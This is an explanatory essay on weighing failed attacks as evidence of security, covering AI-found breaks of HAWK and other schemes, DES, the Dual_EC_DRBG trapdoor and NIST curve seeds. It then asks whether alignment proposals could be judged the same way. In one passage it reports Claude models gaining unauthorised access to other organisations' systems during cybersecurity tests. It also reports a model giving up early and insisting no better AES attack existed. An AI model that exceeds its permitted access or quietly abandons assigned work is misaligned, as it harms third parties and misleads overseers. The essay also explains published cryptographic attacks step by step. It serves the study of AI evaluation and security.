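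GOST divides its key into eight pieces and uses them in order three times, then once in reverse. For about one block in 2^32, the last 16 rounds cancel out, so Isobe had to attack only the first 16. Analysts already knew about this cancellation. The attacks on GOST are far from practical, but they suggest that the cipher had gone unbroken mainly because it had received little attention. Shamir's attack on Merkle-Hellman required a new tool as well as attention.

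### Estimating attention

The number of published attacks on a design roughly measures how much attention it has received. The number of independent authors is a better measure, since ten papers from one group may all use the same idea. Designers' analyses of their own work count for less, because designers may overlook the same flaws in the analysis that they overlooked in the design.

When the best attack on a cipher is old, the cipher may be strong or analysts may have neglected it. The attack on seven rounds of AES-128 remained the best for 13 years while many people tried to improve it, which is evidence of strength. A record of the same age on an obscure cipher may only mean that the one person attacking it stopped. A wide variety of attempted techniques is more reassuring than an old record. Analysts have attacked AES with differentials, large precomputed tables, systems of equations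 and related keys, so any remaining flaw would have to be one that all of these missed.

Prizes and challenge instances give people a reason to look for attacks, but an unsolved challenge may be a neglected one. In November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an internal model had solved dozens of previously unsolved instances in public cryptographic challenges. It did so partly with better-engineered programs that ran hundreds to tens of thousands of times faster than earlier ones, so the instances had remained unsolved partly because nobody had written a good enough program.

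### HAWK before the attack

HAWK is a lattice signature scheme that its designers made as small and fast as they could. They entered it in NIST's contest for additional signature schemes, and it survived two rounds of review over two years. In May 2026 it was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that advanced to the third round.

HAWK's record already contained warnings. Pulles, one of its designers, said in lecture slides that it had "dodged two bullets". One known algorithm solves a smaller version of HAWK's underlying problem, and another solves the full-sized version in different number systems. In 2024 other researchers found a symmetry that defeated one of HAWK's two hardness assumptions, and the designers reworded the assumption to exclude it. A year later van Gent and Pulles wrote in *HAWK* that this assumption had received limited attention, citing two papers on it,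 one by HAWK's own designers.

NIST knew it needed more analysis of the candidate signature schemes. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged people to attack the remaining candidates and look for errors in their proofs. When NIST advanced HAWK, it said a primary challenge would be to understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" (quoted by a participant in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

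### How the attack works

HAWK's private key is a set of vectors that generates the grid of whole-number points, in 1,024 dimensions for HAWK-512. The public key gives only the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. An attacker who finds any set of grid vectors with the same lengths and angles can forge signatures.

Van Gent and Pulles showed that a symmetry of the grid would make this much easier. Swapping the two axes of a flat grid leaves only the points on the diagonal in place. Similarly, a suitable symmetry of HAWK's grid leaves a smaller grid fixed, with at most half as many dimensions, and an attacker can search that instead. Anyone can compute a few symmetries from the public key, but these don't help. Van Gent and Pulles took their result as evidence that useful symmetries are hard to find, though they acknowledged that HAWK's problem might be easier than people assumed.

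Claude Mythos Preview found a useful symmetry. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain the attack, which works as follows for HAWK-512:

1. The entries of the private key *B* are polynomials in a number ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ changes the sign of every odd power and produces a second matrix, *B*′. The attacker wants *V* = *B*⁻¹*B*′, which provides the symmetry.
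2. The attacker doesn't know *B*, but *V* satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The whole-number solutions form a lattice with 512 dimensions, and *V* is one of its 514 shortest vectors.
3. This lattice is almost an ordinary grid, except that nearly half of its directions are longer by a factor of √2. A known algorithm finds the shortest vectors by searching in 257 dimensions at a time, and a check for odd and even entries picks out *V* and −*V*.
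4. The attacker uses *V* to construct the smaller grid of van Gent and Pulles, and searches it for a working key.

Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, had published the algorithm in the third step. The attack lacked only a way to compute *V* from the public key. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had all used a different symmetry, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. According to Straznickas and Weis, NIST wrote in its second-round report that those techniques appeared not to apply to HAWK. That was true, but the earlier attackers' failures were little evidence about whether attacks using other symmetries would work.

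| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 |

According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers published HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, as a target for attackers and not as a proposed standard. Anthropic's program recovered a HAWK-256 key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on 96 processor cores. At 3 billion cycles a second per core, that is about 2^52 cycles, so either each of the estimated 2^38 operations takes thousands of cycles or the estimate leaves out some of the work.

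Attacks on the two larger versions of HAWK are still far from practical. Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's key strength, but the published bounds for these versions fall by only 28 and 37 per cent in bits. Even so, HAWK-512 no longer meets its 128-bit target. Aumasson notes that the paper's more speculative estimate for HAWK-512 is as low as 81 bits.

### Sixty hours after two years

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. Several copies of the model worked together, supervised by a person who was not an expert in lattices. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

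A model took less than three days to find an attack that experts had missed in two years of review, though the experts had already done much of the work. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and van Gent thought that only one modest step had been missing. A human reached similar results later the same week. Thomas Espitau, who has also published research on HAWK, still called the attack perhaps the most significant cryptanalytic result of the year in Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*.

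The attack in the 2025 paper needed one more step to work, which is different from making no progress. The paper probably made the flaw much easier to find, for people as well as for models. A judge should therefore have become less confident in HAWK when it appeared, even though the abstract said the work did not affect HAWK's security.

Interest in HAWK was also growing. In June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues published another study of its security, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) refuted a separate claim about attackers who register public keys of their own choosing. HAWK's reference program accepted such keys with almost no checks.

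Anthropic told the designers about its attack in June and published it on 28 July. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed most of HAWK's advantage in size and speed, so the designers withdrew the scheme. "We went one step too far," Ducas said, comparing HAWK with the lattice schemes that NIST has already standardized. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal, and none of the eight remaining candidates is a lattice scheme. The attack doesn't work on the related scheme Falcon, and a version of HAWK built on certain other number systems would also avoid it. Ducas wants to continue the research without the pressure of a contest.

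### Schemes that few people had examined

New papers get even less scrutiny than contest entries. The eight constructions that Olejnik and Naskrecki broke came from the research literature. *AI grinding* describes one of them, a method for computing on encrypted data. Its designers submitted the paper in May 2026, and a journal published it in August. Olejnik, who has no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, began examining it that month and found the flaw the same day.

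The scheme hides its private key behind random noise, then encodes the noise. For a family of noise distributions that the paper allows, the encoding removes the noise completely, so anyone can usually calculate the private key from the public one. The commitment scheme among the eight failed because its verifier accepts a multiplier of zero, which turns the equation it checks into 0 = 0. A careful reader could have found either mistake, and the fact that nobody did until August mainly shows how few people had looked.

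Old designs can be just as neglected. Waterfall and Blender entered the SHA-3 competition in 2008 and did not get past the first round. Earlier attacks on Waterfall's collision resistance had been theoretical, but MiniMax's model found real collisions in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. It found collisions in full Blender in under three seconds and took about six seconds to recover a key for ROLLO-I, a post-quantum candidate that had reached NIST's second round.

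In the official program for the signature scheme DRS, the model found that someone had typed "&" instead of "&&". As a result, anyone could forge signatures using only the public key. The faulty code had been public since 2017.

### How often AI models find a flaw

To interpret a failed search for attacks, a judge needs to know how often the same searcher finds attacks that exist. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence by testing five AI models on 191 designs, mainly from four NIST contests. Each model received a design's source code and had to write a program that could, for example, recover a key or forge a message. The researchers ran the program against fresh secrets, so a plausible but false claim scored nothing.

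Of the 191 designs, 49 had a known practical attack, and nearly all of the other 142 had none. The models attacked those 142 at full strength and in three weakened versions. The table gives the percentage of designs each model broke in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Known practical attack | Easy version | Medium version | Hard version | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
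| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and MiniMax has since broken more of the designs.

The last column overstates the models' success against the designs themselves. Together the models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength, but ten of these breaks exploited programming errors and two exploited gaps in a specification. Only the other two, against SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the designs, both apparently unknown before.

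SpoC is an authenticated cipher from NIST's lightweight cryptography contest. One version skips an initial scrambling step when it encrypts an empty message with no accompanying data. An attacker who sees two chosen encryptions can work out the cipher's whole internal state and run it backwards to find the key. KINDI is a public-key scheme that leaves out a standard check during decryption. Its designers offered a proof that the check was unnecessary, but the proof wrongly assumed that only one ciphertext could decrypt to each value.

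Mythos 5 broke 42 of the 49 designs with known attacks. If it found unknown flaws as often, a failed search would reduce a 10 per cent chance of a practical flaw to 1.6 per cent. But models may have read about the known attacks in training. Of five models, two found the flaw in SpoC and one found the flaw in KINDI, which is three successes out of a possible ten. At that rate, a failed search by one model would only reduce the chance to 7.2 per cent. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the success rate leaves out flaws that all five models missed.

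A single failed run is especially weak evidence that a scheme is strong. None of the models broke SIKE within the time limit, although the published attack takes about an hour. On the Korean signature scheme AIMer, Mythos 5 failed when it could request unlimited data but succeeded when it could request much less. According to Fluri and colleagues, the models usually identified the right weakness and then ran out of time while writing the attack. Someone judging a scheme would learn more from the logs of such a run than from the score.

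### Checking what a model reports

Models can also give up too early. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) warns that a model may abandon an approach because earlier papers call it blocked, even if the obstacle applies only to one version of it. In Anthropic's work on AES, for example, Mythos Preview at first insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks and tried to switch to other ciphers. A researcher had to tell it repeatedly to keep looking for something new. If he had accepted the first answer, the result would have looked like another failed attack on AES.

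Anthropic says the search for the AES attack, like the one for HAWK, cost about $100,000. The model took a week to find the attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Neither was an expert in cryptography, so specialists might have been quicker. Checking the attack on HAWK only required running the program.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), expects that checking results will limit progress for some time. He finds that AI models are better at producing results that look right than ones that are. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the right theorem was proved. Olejnik similarly found it easy to generate ideas but hard to weed out the bad ones.

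### Where more analysis is likely to find flaws

Another reason Aumasson believes language models won't break established symmetric designs is that cryptanalysts often discover statistical patterns by running tests, without knowing why the patterns exist. He thinks this makes the task harder for a language model.

Green agrees about symmetric ciphers, which he thinks are too messy to untangle with extra reasoning alone, but he worries more about public-key cryptography. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical structure that the key's owner can exploit but an attacker can't, and cryptographers know only a handful of suitable ones. Green believes that too few people have studied any of them, including RSA, to be certain that no better attacks exist. He worries most about newer areas such as lattices and error-correcting codes. The attack on HAWK supports his view, since it combined well-known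 tools that nobody had put together.

Anthropic warns that many ciphers protecting modern systems have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain flaws that models will soon find. Being symmetric did not protect SpoC, Waterfall or Blender. Aumasson's confidence is reasonable for AES and SHA-3, which have messy designs and have had decades of attention, but it doesn't extend to an obscure cipher in a car key or a payment terminal.

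### Publishing the searches that failed

AI companies can now run searches that few university groups could afford, and outsiders hear mainly about the successful ones. In its statement on Anthropic's lattice results, CIRG urged these companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

Anthropic reported that it failed to find a better attack on unstructured lattices and found only small improvements to attacks on Salsa20 and the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon. But it gave costs only for its attacks on HAWK and AES, so readers can't tell how much work went into the others.

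A useful report of a failed search would include the model, the budget, the methods tried, and whether the same setup could find known flaws in similar designs. Companies have some reason not to publish this, because a list of systems that were almost broken would also help attackers. They could share those cases with the designers first, as Anthropic did with HAWK, and immediately publish the searches that clearly failed.

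## Checking the designers and standard-setters: DES, Dual_EC_DRBG and unexplained constants

Intelligence agencies have long searched for attacks in secret, and some have also helped write public standards. Such an agency can strengthen a design against attacks unknown to outsiders, or build in a weakness that only it can use. The NSA has done the first and almost certainly the second. In both cases, the public saw the numbers without the reasons for choosing them.

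### The secret S-box rules of DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES encrypts 64-bit blocks in 16 rounds under a 56-bit key. Its only nonlinear parts are eight S-boxes, each replacing six bits with four. The NSA advised IBM on the design. The government published the whole algorithm but not the criteria used to choose the S-boxes, and many people suspected that the S-boxes contained a trapdoor, a weakness known only to whoever put it there.

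Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke eight rounds of DES in a few minutes on a PC and up to 15 rounds with less work than trying all 2^56 keys. Two years later they extended the attack to all 16 rounds, but it needed about 2^47 chosen plaintexts, so the victim would have to encrypt more than a petabyte of text for the attacker. They also found that rearranging the S-boxes reduced the data needed to about 2^38 plaintexts. Random S-boxes reduced it to about 2^21, so IBM's tables were clearly much better than random ones.

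Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why. IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and called it the "T attack". One of their rules was that no prediction about a single S-box could be right more than a quarter of the time. They also looked for the pattern that would help an attacker most, in which three neighbouring S-boxes receive a difference in every second round and all three cancel it. They chose and arranged the S-boxes to make this as unlikely as they could, which left a probability of

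7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

Biham and Shamir's attack needs the pattern to hold for 12 rounds, so the cancellation has to happen six times. The probability of this is (1/234)^6, or about 2^-47, which accounts for the amount of data they needed.

IBM kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the technique and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries. The secrecy therefore hid a strength, but nobody outside IBM and the NSA could have known that in 1977, and the NSA would have had just as much reason to keep a trapdoor secret.

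### Matsui's linear attack

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a cryptographer at Mitsubishi Electric, found an attack that needs less data. Linear cryptanalysis uses an equation of this form:

(some plaintext bits) ⊕ (some ciphertext bits) = (some key bits).

The attacker looks for bits that make the equation true slightly more or less than half the time. The right-hand side is the same for every message, so the attacker computes the left-hand side for many known plaintexts and counts the results. The more common value reveals one bit of information about the key.

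Matsui's most useful starting point was the fifth S-box. One of its input bits equals the XOR of its four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, instead of the expected 32. The probability is therefore 12/64, and its distance from one half, 0.3125, is called the bias. Joining two approximations gives a bias of twice the product of their biases, so two like this one would give 2 × 0.3125², or about 0.195. The bias shrinks further as the attacker covers more rounds, and Matsui's best equation for 14 rounds had a bias of about 2^-21. The number of plaintexts needed grows with one over the square of the bias, which gives roughly 2^42 for this equation. Matsui used 2^43. In 1994 he recovered a DES key with 12 workstations in 50 days, including 40 days to produce the plaintexts and ciphertexts.

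IBM had only partly protected DES against linear cryptanalysis. Coppersmith writes that the design rules kept each single output bit of an S-box from being close to a linear function of the input, but as far as he remembered, they didn't cover combinations of output bits. The pattern in the fifth S-box combines all four output bits. Either the NSA did not know about linear cryptanalysis in the 1970s, or it knew and did not tell IBM. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since then, and that Coppersmith declined to answer.

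### Short keys, in public and in secret

The serious weakness of DES was its key length, which anyone could see. IBM wanted 64 bits, the NSA argued for 48, and they settled on 56. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-search machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. At that speed, it could have tried every 56-bit key in about nine days, every 48-bit key in less than an hour, and every 64-bit key in about six and a half years.

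Two European ciphers had a similar weakness, but their designs were secret, so users could not see it. GEA-1 protected mobile internet traffic from the late 1990s and had a 64-bit key. In 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues obtained the algorithm and found that it offered only 40 bits of security. GEA-1 loads its key into three registers, two of which hold 64 bits in total. Those two should have 2^64 possible combined starting states, but the way the cipher fills them allows only 2^40. An attacker can try all of these and look up the third register in a table. The researchers generated a million random sets of registers and found none nearly as weak, so they concluded that the flaw was deliberate. ETSI, the European standards body responsible, confirmed that the designers had followed export rules that limited the cipher's strength.

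TEA1 is one of the ciphers in TETRA, a radio system used by police forces and power companies. (It is unrelated to TEA, the cipher in the first Xbox.) In 2023 the Dutch company Midnight Blue extracted TEA1 from a radio and found that the cipher compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. An ordinary PC can try all 4.3 billion possible 32-bit keys in about a minute. ETSI again cited export rules, and later published the TETRA algorithms.

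Critics of DES could calculate the cost of a key search before anyone used the cipher. Buyers of TETRA radios, however, had to trust the stated key length of 80 bits, which no outsider publicly corrected for more than 25 years. Anyone judging an unpublished algorithm should therefore treat even its key length as an unverified claim.

### The trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys. It usually gets them from a generator, which expands a short random starting value into a long sequence. In 2006 NIST standardized four generators, including the NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG, which was far slower than the others. Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and the standard did not explain how *Q* was chosen.

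On an elliptic curve, multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but finding the number from the two points is the discrete-logarithm problem. Write x(*R*) for the first coordinate of a point *R*. With a secret state *s*, the generator works like this on the 256-bit curve:

1. It computes a new state, *t* = x(*sP*).
2. It computes x(*tQ*), drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
3. For the next block, it replaces *t* with x(*tP*) and repeats the second step.

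Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Whoever picks the points can easily arrange this, by choosing a number *e*, setting *Q* = *eP* and calculating *d* from *e*. That person can predict the generator from a single block:

1. The attacker tries all 2^16 values of the missing bits. About half of them give the first coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves some 32,000 candidates for *tQ*.
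2. The attacker multiplies each candidate by *d*. For the right one, the result is *d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*, and x(*tP*) is the generator's next state.
3. The attacker runs the generator from each candidate state and compares the result with a few more bytes of real output. Usually only one matches.

From then on the attacker knows every number the generator will produce, including any used as secret keys. Without *d*, the attacker would have to solve a discrete-logarithm problem that takes about 2^128 operations. Years of failed attacks would therefore not have shown whether the trapdoor existed, so cryptographers judging the generator had to ask who had chosen *Q* and how.

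In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* came from. A colleague working on the draft replied that *Q* was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had rejected another way of generating it and had not allowed him to discuss the idea in public. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the trapdoor in a short conference talk, without claiming that anyone knew *d*. They suggested changing the points and outputting fewer bits. If the generator dropped 128 bits instead of 16, an attacker would have 2^128 values to try. But the standard fixed the size of the output, and products had to use the official points to get government certification.

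In September 2013 newspapers, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had put a weakness into a NIST standard. NIST immediately advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in a widely used software library.

The network company Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own *Q*. It believed this was safe because the software passed the output through a second generator, but a programming error skipped that step. The rest of the trapdoor was therefore already in place when intruders replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different point in 2012, and they changed little more than that constant. Anyone who knew the *d* matching the new point could decrypt traffic through the firewalls. Juniper didn't notice the change until December 2015.

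### NIST's reforms and the refusal of Simon and Speck

NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. It also asked an outside panel, including Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review how it develops standards. The panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published principles for its cryptographic work, including openness and transparency, and described its relationship with the NSA.

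These reforms did little for the NSA's reputation abroad. In June 2013, the month of the first Snowden reports, the agency published two small, fast block ciphers, Simon for hardware and Speck for software. It then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected that the NSA would not fully explain its design choices, and some said they did not trust it. The NSA withdrew the smaller versions, but ISO still rejected the rest in 2018.

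Simon and Speck had held up reasonably well against attacks, which reached roughly 70 per cent of their rounds, about as far as in AES-128. The designs also have no obvious place for a trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. The ISO delegates may well have rejected two sound ciphers, but they had other lightweight ciphers to choose from, so rejecting these had little downside. Google made the same choice in 2018, when it dropped a plan to encrypt cheap Android phones with Speck and built a replacement on 12-round ChaCha.

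### Constants chosen to be above suspicion

Most designs need some arbitrary numbers, and designers often take them from a source that nobody could have manipulated. SHA-256, for example, uses the first 32 bits of the fractional parts of the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. Designers can also publish a seed and use its hash as the constant, since nobody can work backwards from a chosen constant to a seed that produces it.

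But a designer can try many seeds and keep the one that gives the best result. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), presented as a guide to manipulating future standards, examines this problem for elliptic curves. It describes a standard as a protocol between two users and a central authority called Jerry, who must supply a curve with supporting data that the public will accept.

"How to Manipulate Curve Standards: A White Paper for the Black Hat" showed that using digits of well-known constants also leaves plenty of freedom. A dishonest standard-setter can choose among π, *e* and many other constants, as well as hash functions, ways of writing the number in binary and rules for rejecting a curve. Each choice looks natural, and twenty choices with two options each give about a million different curves. The paper reports generating more than a million curves this way and presents one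 with the hexadecimal digits BADA55 in a coefficient. Those six digits have a 2^-24 chance of appearing at any given place, and a 224-bit number has 51 places for them, so a million such numbers should contain about three examples. The standard-setter could find a curve with a secret weakness in the same way if one curve in a million had it.

### The seeds of NIST's elliptic curves

The best-known suspicious constants belong to the curves that NIST standardized in 2000. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives their form as

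*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

and explains that the suspicion concerned *b*. NIST derived it by hashing a 160-bit seed, and the NSA had supplied the seeds without any explanation. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated them, recalled hashing a joke phrase about himself and a colleague called Bob, but he couldn't remember the wording. In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the answer.

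Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced the solution in October 2026. Solinas had used drand48, a standard Unix random number generator, and started it from the computer's clock. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how Claude worked this out. In some of the seeds, every 32-bit word began with a zero, which had about a 1 in 5,810 probability of happening by chance. One of the generator's functions returns 31 bits, which would produce this pattern. Claude then used lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a lattice, to recover the generator's internal state, and ran the generator backwards to the starting time.

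Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The most widely used curve, P-256, comes from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and its seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

This leaves far less room for manipulation. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, so even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable seeds after it, it had only about 2^30 (a billion) options. A method that Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 for hiding a weak curve needed 2^70 options. Valsorda concludes that the NSA could not have deliberately chosen a curve from a small weak class.

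The program skipped about half of the usable seeds, including an earlier one for P-256, and nobody knows why. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug, but none fitted well. His count of 16 usable seeds already allows for the skipped ones.

The finding also does not rule out common weaknesses. If one curve in a thousand had a weakness known only to the NSA, a billion options would be more than enough to find one. If every curve of that size were weak, the NSA would not have needed to choose.

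### Official advice without reasons

That last possibility became much more serious within two months. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The agencies did not say which schemes were affected, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

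In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda tried to identify the schemes from the advisory's details. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but still accepted RSA as a stopgap. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including the P-256 he had recommended in October, were probably broken or much weaker than the 128-bit security they were supposed to provide. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin inferred the same from the NSA's advice in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), and added that the continued acceptance of RSA suggests no progress on factoring.

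Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the agency might have listed them again even without a new attack. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, goes further than Valsorda and suspects that the NSA had known of an attack since 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its list of approved algorithms. That would repeat the history of DES, but so far it is only a guess. The NSA may have wanted larger curves just for a higher security level.

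The AI companies have since confirmed that they found weaknesses. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports a joint statement in which the two companies said the work of their unreleased models did not immediately endanger the public, but recommended a faster move to post-quantum schemes. Outsiders can't check any of this, much as they couldn't check the S-boxes in 1977. But they can act without knowing who is right because, as Hurst points out, users had already planned to replace elliptic curves, and both readings of the advice lead them to do it sooner.

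## Whether alignment proposals could be judged by a record of failed attacks

The AI companies whose unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography also make claims about how their models behave, and outsiders have as much trouble checking those claims. The claims depend on alignment proposals, which are methods meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Some proposals are ways to train a model, and others are ways to check what a trained model is doing. Nobody can prove that a proposal works on a large model, and a model with a serious fault can pass ordinary tests, just as a weak cipher can. Researchers might therefore judge these proposals as cryptographers judge ciphers, by what capable attackers have tried and failed to do.

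### What a record of attacks needs

Failed attacks on AES are informative because six conditions hold:

- The target stays the same. AES has not changed since 2001, so an attack that failed in 2005 still counts.
- The claim is exact, such as 2^128 operations to find a key.
- Everyone agrees on what a break is, for example a recovered key or a forged message.
- Checking a break takes little work.
- Analysts can weaken the target by degrees, usually by removing rounds, and measure how far their attacks get.
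- Outsiders have both the access and the motive to attack.

Alignment proposals meet these conditions only in part. A developer can freeze a model by publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but the leading companies keep theirs private and replace their models every few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 only 84 days later. For the newer model, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic. It could send the model requests for ten business days, whereas analysts had a year to attack the AES candidates in the first round alone.

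Freezing a model would solve only part of this problem, because an alignment proposal is a method for producing models, and attackers can only test the models it has produced. AES is the same function on every computer, whereas applying a training method to a larger model produces a new model, which may be vulnerable to attacks that failed on the old one.

Exact claims are also rare. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly addresses this by dividing its argument about misalignment into numbered claims, so a critic can see which step to attack. But one claim is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", which no single observation would refute.

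People also disagree about what counts as a break. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers often use one language model to judge whether another has produced something harmful. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. An attacker can also ask a model to repeat a harmful text, which produces harmful output without revealing any new weakness.

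Checking for failures can take an enormous amount of work. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had found these by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, and that the company noticed the gap only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

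Nobody has found a good equivalent of removing rounds. The obvious candidate is testing a smaller model, which may behave well only because it can't carry out anything worse. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. An organiser could instead limit the attacker, for example by restricting how much text they may add.

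Many people want to attack AI models, but companies decide who gets more than ordinary access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Cipher designers avoid this conflict by keeping only the key secret, but a language model has no such key.

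### Defences against adversarial examples

Research on image classifiers comes closest to meeting the six conditions. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a program mislabel it. Researchers who propose a defence typically claim that the program will keep a certain accuracy even if an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8/256 of its range. That is an exact claim about a fixed program, and anyone can check an attack by running the program on the altered image. Reducing the permitted change makes the attacker's task harder, somewhat as adding rounds to a cipher does.

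*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. The attacks kept to the limits each paper had set for its attacker, so a successful attack directly refuted the paper's claim.

An attacker normally computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the program's error, then takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless, but the images that fooled the program still existed. Some defences cleaned each image before classifying it, using a step that has no gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as usual but computed the gradient as if cleaning had left the image unchanged. Cleaning changes an image only slightly, so the approximate gradient was accurate enough to follow over many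 steps.

These attacks reduced the accuracy of four defences to zero and of two others to 5 and 9 per cent. The seventh kept 55 per cent, although the idea behind it offered no protection in principle. These figures are for each defence alone, though some of the seven were meant to be combined with another method. The two defences that did not hide the gradient both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. One of them kept 47 per cent accuracy, and the attacks did not disprove its designers' claims.

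Athalye and colleagues also described five signs that a defence was only hiding its gradient, such as a one-step attack working better than a repeated one. They warned that the signs might not catch every case. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers nevertheless began to treat passing all five checks as sufficient. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry broke 13 more published defences. The designers had tried to test these with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defence, but not hard enough.

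Cryptographers also break most weak designs quickly, but their contests produce designs that withstand years of further attacks. Few defenses against small changes to an image survived, and those were only partly effective. Rando and colleagues write that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The attacks were still useful because they showed which approach was worth pursuing and stopped people from relying on the others.

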